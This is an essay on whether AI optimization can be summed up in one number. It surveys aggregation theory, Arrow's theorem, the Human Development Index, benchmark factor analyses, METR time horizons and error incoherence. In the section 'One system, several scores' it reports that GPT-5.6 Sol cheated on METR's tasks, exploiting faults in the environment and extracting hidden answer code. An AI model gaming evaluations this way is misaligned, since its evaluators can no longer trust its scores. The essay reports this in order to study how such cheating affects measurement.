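A set of functions can represent incomparability. One system ranks above another only if no function gives it a lower number and at least one gives it a higher number. The five scores of a profile are already such a set. According to *Partial representations of orderings* (2024), such a set exists for every transitive ordering, however many pairs the ordering leaves unranked. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the functions can even be continuous under surprisingly weak conditions, unless the set has to be finite.

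The economist Amartya Sen used a similar idea for cases where people disagree about weights. His intersection approach accepts a ranking only if every reasonable set of weights supports it. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Dominance does not rank the fire against no fire, because Nero gained, but no reasonable weighting would favour the fire.

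Suppose one system scores 8 for robustness and 4 for strength, while another scores 5 and 6. The first system has the higher weighted average whenever robustness gets more than 40% of the weight. People who give robustness 50%, 60% or 80% therefore agree on the ranking even though they disagree on the weights. If 30% is also a reasonable weight, the systems are incomparable, because reasonable weights then produce different rankings.

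Even loose limits on the weights make many more pairs comparable. If two scores are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, dominance leaves half of all pairs incomparable. Requiring that neither score count more than twice as much as the other reduces this to about a fifth. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) combines Sen's argument with Evren and Ok's sets of functions for problems such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

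### Sums and products

A weighted sum is the simplest way to get one number, but the result depends on the units used. The table combines the bits of A, B and C with the number of starting states, out of 1,024, from which each succeeds.

| System | Bits + successful share (as a fraction) | Bits + successful share (in percent) | Bits × successful starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.05 | 14.9 | 500 |
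| B | 2.78 | 80.1 | 1,600 |
| C | 6.98 | 103.7 | 6,000 |

Writing the share as a percentage instead of a fraction moves A from first to last. An analyst can prevent this by adjusting the weight whenever the unit changes, but that requires a reason for the original weight.

Some undominated profiles never have the highest weighted sum. Suppose three systems have the profiles (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the first dimension has weight w and the second 1 − w, the three sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so the third system never ranks first.

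Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains when a method of this kind finds every undominated option. The main condition is that mixtures of the options are also available. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates (0.4, 0.4). This is a good reason to reject the balanced system if only averages over many uses matter. But someone who needs a single robot that is both fairly strong and fairly robust can't get one by tossing a coin between a strong, fragile robot and a weak, robust one.

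Evren also describes a method from economics that maximizes one score while holding the others fixed. A version that sets minimums for the other scores, instead of fixing them, can select the balanced system. For example, if we require at least 0.3 on the first dimension and then maximize the second, this version selects (0.4, 0.4).

Multiplying the two dimensions also ranks the balanced system first, since its product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the other two products are zero. Changing the units doesn't affect this ranking, because writing the share in percent multiplies every product by the same number.

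However, multiplying scores only makes sense if each score has a meaningful zero. Suppose one system has a utility of 1 and a robustness of 4, and another has 2 and 3. Their products are 4 and 6. Adding 10 to both utilities changes nothing of substance, but the products become 44 and 36, which reverses the ranking.

Multiplying the scores can also rank profiles wrongly when some scores are negative. The product for (−2, −3) is 6 and the product for (1, 1) is only 1, even though (1, 1) is higher on both dimensions. Impact can be negative, so a product isn't a safe way to combine scores that include it.

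### Votes and Arrow's theorem

A majority vote among the measures avoids units because it uses only the order in which each measure ranks the systems. But the votes on A, B and C form a cycle, with A above C, C above B and B above A.

Leaving only one pair unranked, such as A and B, doesn't break the cycle, because if A ranks above C and C ranks above B, then A must rank above B. Eckersley proves in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that escaping any such cycle requires leaving at least two pairs unranked. Dominance leaves all three unranked here.

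Another method gives each system a point for every rival it beats on each measure. A, B and C then tie with 3 points each. If a fourth system, D, is added that comes second on improbability, behind A, and last on robustness and impact, A has 6 points while B and C have 5 each. Adding D breaks the tie in A's favor, even though A beats D on every measure and nothing about A, B or C has changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that problems of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose a rule combines the orders of three or more systems on each dimension into one overall ranking. Whatever those orders are, the ranking compares every pair of systems and contains no cycles. Suppose also that a system that is higher on every dimension always ranks higher overall, and that the ranking of two systems never depends on a third. Then whichever system is higher on one particular dimension always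 ranks higher overall, regardless of the other dimensions.

Weymark's *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* studies rankings that may leave some pairs of systems unranked. There is then a group of dimensions such that a system higher on every dimension in the group ranks higher overall, and two systems stay unranked if any two dimensions in the group order them in opposite ways. If the group includes all the dimensions, the result is essentially dominance. A smaller group leaves fewer pairs unranked, but the dimensions outside it can matter only when systems tie on some dimension inside it.

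### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

Arrow's theorem uses only orders, and scores often contain more information than that. Hedden and Nebel distinguish three main kinds of scale:

- **Ordinal:** only the order has meaning.
- **Interval:** ratios of differences have meaning too, as with utilities or degrees Celsius.
- **Ratio:** zero also has a meaning, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

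A profile of optimization probably mixes different types of scale. Time and energy are measured on ratio scales, and utilities on an interval scale. Robustness may be only ordinal, if all we know is that one system withstands more than another.

Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that the extra information doesn't help if the dimensions fall into two or more groups and nobody can compare amounts across groups. As Hedden and Nebel state her theorem, it applies to complete rankings that depend only on the scores and place one system above another if it scores higher on every dimension. Neither tiny changes in the scores nor a change of scale within a group may overturn a clear ranking. Under these conditions, one group determines the whole ranking, and the others don't even break ties.

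Two dimensions on ratio scales are enough to show why. Suppose we are comparing (1, −1) with (0, 0). If we measure the first dimension in units a thousand times larger and the second in units a thousand times smaller, (1, −1) becomes (0.001, −1,000), while (0, 0) stays the same. If units don't matter, (1, −1) and (0.001, −1,000) must compare with (0, 0) in the same way.

The point (1, −1) can't tie with (0, 0), because by the same reasoning (2, −0.5) would tie with (0, 0) too, although it is higher than (1, −1) on both dimensions. If points with a gain on the first dimension and a loss on the second rank above (0, 0), the slightest gain outweighs any loss. If they rank below it, the slightest loss outweighs any gain. Ordinal and interval scales allow the same changes of unit, so the argument applies to them too. The trouble with negative scores therefore isn't specific to products.

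One could rank systems by some dimensions first and use the others only to break ties. Hedden and Nebel consider this too extreme for most concepts, and it seems too extreme for optimization as well. If bits came first, a system with a tiny advantage in bits would rank above one that was far more robust.

Their own solution is to reject the condition about scales. If every number in a list of lengths doubles, somebody may have switched from inches to half-inches, or the objects may really be twice as long. The ranking shouldn't depend on the choice of unit, but it may depend on the real lengths. A rule can allow for this by stating its units. For example, it could count one bit as equal to 10 percentage points of successful starting states. C then scores 15.8, A 10.5 and B 9.8, whether someone records the share in percent or as a fraction.

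This answers Khmelnitskaya's theorem, but somebody still has to decide that a bit is worth 10 percentage points. At 1 point per bit the order is C, B, A, and at 100 points per bit it is A, C, B. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular rule, and accept that there may be no fact about which rule fits a given concept. But they favour the view that with comparisons such as "more democratic", any two cases either tie or one ranks higher, which conflicts with Sen's approach.

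### The case for one number

The best argument for a single number is that the five dimensions may all describe the same thing under different conditions. Let S be how well a system does in one case, which consists of a goal, a baseline, a starting state with its disturbances, a deadline and a budget. Strength is S in a single case. Breadth depends on how S varies between goals, robustness on how it varies between starting states and disturbances, horizon on deadlines, and efficiency on budgets. Anyone who knows how often each case will arise can then calculate

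overall score = Σ P(case) × S(case)

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is an average of this type, with weights that favour simple environments. A specific use can supply less arbitrary weights. Suppose a warehouse needs a robot to deliver parcels. Robot X delivers 95% of them when the aisles are clear but only 20% when they are blocked, while robot Y delivers 80% in either case. If the aisles are blocked for 10% of parcels, X delivers 87.5% overall and is the better choice. If they are blocked for a third of parcels, X delivers 70% and Y is better. The owner can choose between the robots using a record of how often the aisles are blocked, without deciding how much robustness is worth in general.

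This also explains why the weights seem to change between settings. The philosopher Michael Morreau suggests that simplicity might count for more when judging theories in physics than in ecology. Hedden and Nebel reply that such a difference is a sign that we haven't found the most basic dimensions. In the warehouse, the basic quantity is the share of parcels delivered, and robustness matters more to that share where aisles are blocked more often.

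However, choosing the weights still requires a judgement about how bad each failure is. Suppose the parcels that meet a blocked aisle are urgent medicines, and failing to deliver one is three times as bad as failing to deliver an ordinary parcel. With 10% of parcels blocked, the average loss is 0.285 for X and 0.24 for Y, so Y is now the better robot. The owner can't get the factor of three from the record of blocked aisles. Both the record and the factor depend on the warehouse and its owner, so the same robot would get a different score elsewhere.

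Baselines fit the formula least well. Goals, obstacles and deadlines each arise with some frequency, but a baseline is an analyst's choice of what to compare a system with, so no record of the warehouse could show how often each one applies. A single number is therefore a good way to choose a robot for this warehouse but a poor way to judge which robot optimizes more.

### The Human Development Index

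Economists have had much the same dispute about measuring countries' development. Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Sen, who helped create it, at first opposed reducing development to one crude number. Mahbub ul Haq, who led the project, argued that only a single number could compete with national income for public attention.

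The index originally averaged the three scores, but since 2010 it has used the cube root of their product. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income, while another scores 0.65 for all three. The first country ranks higher under the old formula (0.70 to 0.65) but lower under the new one (0.62 to 0.65). Both formulas treat the three scores equally, so choosing equal weights isn't enough to determine which country is more developed.

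The limits of each scale are also choices. A life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 scores 1. Under the old formula, raising the upper limit made each extra year count for less compared with education and income. Under the new one, raising it multiplies every country's index by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Moving the lower limit can still change the ranking, because the new formula multiplies the scores and their product depends on where zero is set.

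The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula put a far lower money value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. This trade-off follows from multiplying the scores, though few people would defend it if somebody proposed it openly. The Programme publishes the three components alongside the index, so readers who reject its trade-offs can apply their own. The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, lets users choose the weights.

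## Do the dimensions rise together in systems that have been measured?

The formula used to combine an index's components matters less when the components rise together. If healthier countries were always richer and better educated, averaging the three scores or multiplying them would produce the same ranking. Likewise, a single number for optimization would lose little in practice if strength, breadth, horizon, robustness and efficiency always rose together.

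Two scores would need a very high correlation to rank systems in nearly the same order. Even with a correlation of 0.9, two scores that follow bell curves put about one pair of systems in seven in opposite orders.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, explains this. Researchers usually measure the pattern by its first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives its typical share as 40–60% of the variance. If every two of K tests have the same correlation r, the share is

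share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 therefore give 55%.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap between tests can produce such a factor without any single ability behind it. If the mind has 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests share 25 skills on average and have a correlation of about 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests then explains about 55% of their variance.

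Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another model in 2006. In it, abilities start out independent but help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading adds vocabulary. If two abilities have independent limits, and each ends up at its own limit plus a quarter of the other's final level, their final levels have a correlation of 0.47.

A single number can summarize people's scores equally well whichever model is right, but the effect of an intervention depends on which one is. Raising a general ability would raise every score, while training one of Thomson's 100 skills would raise scores only on the tests that use it and could weaken the correlation that justified the single number.

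### Factor analyses of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied these methods to 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, and 27 tasks. They found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), which explained 82% of the variance. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The statistical model fitted poorly, and 29 systems is a small sample for 27 tasks. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50), a difference that would not be visible in a single score.

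*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that a few dimensions were enough to describe about 100 public models. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned training computation into ability, so two models can have the same test scores even though one took far more computation to train.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that now combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Models score higher for doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for what such a scale misses. The first component of the data behind the index explained about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. A second component had borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on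 it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Two studies from 2026 found larger first factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed 156 models, and Krakauer had complete data for 19. The table also includes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites.

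| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | About 50% by the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |

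The percentages aren't directly comparable because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variance for 5 tests but only 51% for 39. The choice of tests also matters. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one partly to test collections that don't cover enough of the relevant abilities.

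Differences in release date inflate all these figures. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models of the same year, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each test. If the yearly averages on both tests rise together with a standard deviation of 20 points, the overall correlation is 0.8. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own benchmarks, which have a median rank correlation of 0.73. Some of them cover models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI expects models released so far apart to rank similarly on almost any test. Even with this inflation, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put roughly 23% of model pairs in opposite orders, if the scores follow bell curves.

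Krakauer therefore looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. This could mean models have become more specialized, since the last group includes models trained to reason at length. But with only four models, the first component explains at least a third of the variance in any data, and Krakauer acknowledges the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

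*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. The data would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, a single score will summarize a model's abilities only as long as developers keep improving all of them together.

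Small differences in a combined score may also mean little. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and argue that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise.

All these analyses use data on models' success at different tasks. They support the claim that models that are strong on one kind of test tend to be strong on others, which is about strength and breadth. The data don't include how well a model withstands disturbances or how far ahead it plans, so even a first component that explained 100% of the variance wouldn't show that these two rise with strength and breadth.

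### Task length in human time

METR's "time horizon" comes closer to combining several dimensions. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes skilled people, mostly by timing them, and runs an AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

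The time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead a system plans or, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, how long it can act on its own. When systems complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, partly because they can often write code in one go. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task. A long debugging job in which each repair reveals a new problem does require a system to keep track of what it has tried, but the score doesn't measure how many steps ahead the system looked.

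On its original collection of 170 tasks, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success, its horizon was only 27 minutes. The difference depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of a task, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that k is about 0.58. Suppose another model has a 50% horizon of only 2 hours but a steeper curve, with k = 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes, so it ranks below Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% and above it at 80%.

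The 80% horizon reflects both a model's robustness and how much tasks of the same length vary. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the last group shows variation from one attempt to the next. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates across successive models, so scores do rise together in at least this case. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A rising horizon therefore reflects gains in both strength and robustness, but doesn't show how much of each there was.

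The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between models. When METR moved to a new collection of 228 tasks, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, which reduced Claude's lead over GPT-5 from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original collection that ran from under 2 hours to over 21 hours. Both collections consist mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but different horizons on other kinds of task, including driving and using a computer. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model's horizon on software tasks does not measure its breadth.

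### One system, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same runs. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task.

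| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last rows differ in their target set. Extracting the answer reaches the target if any submission that gets full marks counts, but not if the solution must be found by permitted means. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be much better at getting marks than at solving the tasks as intended. The middle row avoids this choice but has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust, and it regards all values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thinks the model's software and research abilities are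 not far beyond those of rival models.

Scores can also differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's September 2026 tests on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The right figure depends on whether we count those features as part of the system. Someone comparing models should use the same harness for all of them, while a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features needs to know how well the two work together.

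ARC-AGI-3 scores also combine strength with efficiency, because completing a level in more actions than the human median earns less credit. If all levels count equally, one system could score 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the median. Another could get the same score by matching the median on 62.7% of levels and failing the rest. A customer who only needs the games finished would much prefer the first system.

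### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how errors vary when a model attempts the same task repeatedly. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal. They divide errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

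Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance is the spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times and the program passes an automatic test 80% of the time. The error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Across many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass on another try.

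Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers per question in most experiments. Errors were less consistent on questions that led models to reason for longer, and on programming tasks that took more actions.

These could simply be the harder tasks. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. This controls for difficulty, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have one wrong answer that looks right at first glance and several others that seem plausible only after a long argument.

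The results for model size were more mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. Larger networks ended closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

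Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise without a system becoming less robust. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although the large model makes fewer errors and its results vary less. Conversely, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts this consequence in a reply to critics. He says the team revised its blog post to make clear that the measure is separate from total error and from the consistency of successful attempts.

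Critics also objected that, in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show less consistency with greater intelligence. But one of those two is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which 15 people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models, some by intelligence and others by coherence. Neither is strong evidence about large language models. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors on fixed tasks more consistent, fits the results better.

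A system can gain robustness by giving up efficiency. In one experiment, averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question left the bias unchanged and divided the variance by the number of answers. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.13 but takes ten times as much computation. This method rarely works for actions in the real world, because a system usually can't undo them and try again.

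### Dimensions measured separately

None of these studies measures all five dimensions in the same systems.

| Evidence | Dimensions it touches | Dimensions it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analyses of benchmark scores | Strength, breadth | Horizon, robustness, efficiency |
| Ruan | Strength, breadth, efficiency of training | Horizon, robustness |
| METR's time horizons | Strength, some robustness | Breadth, planning horizon, efficiency |
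| ARC-AGI-3 | Strength, some breadth, efficiency in actions | Horizon, robustness |
| Hägele and colleagues | Strength, robustness to chance variation | Breadth, planning horizon, efficiency except when averaging answers |

These studies measure even strength by a success rate or a test score rather than in bits of improbability, because none of them specifies a baseline distribution over outcomes. Robustness here means consistency between attempts, which is easier to achieve than resistance to a deliberate attack. KataGo was superhuman at Go but still lost almost every game to an adversary trained against it. In the 2025 tests of goal-directedness, some models likewise performed well on a subtask but made poor use of that ability in a larger task.

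To find out whether the dimensions rise together, researchers would need a fairly large set of systems, preferably released within a short period, each scored on all five dimensions. With 19 systems, as in Krakauer's main analysis, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.78, so the dimensions could be almost unrelated or could usually agree. With 156 systems, the interval would be about 0.37 to 0.61.
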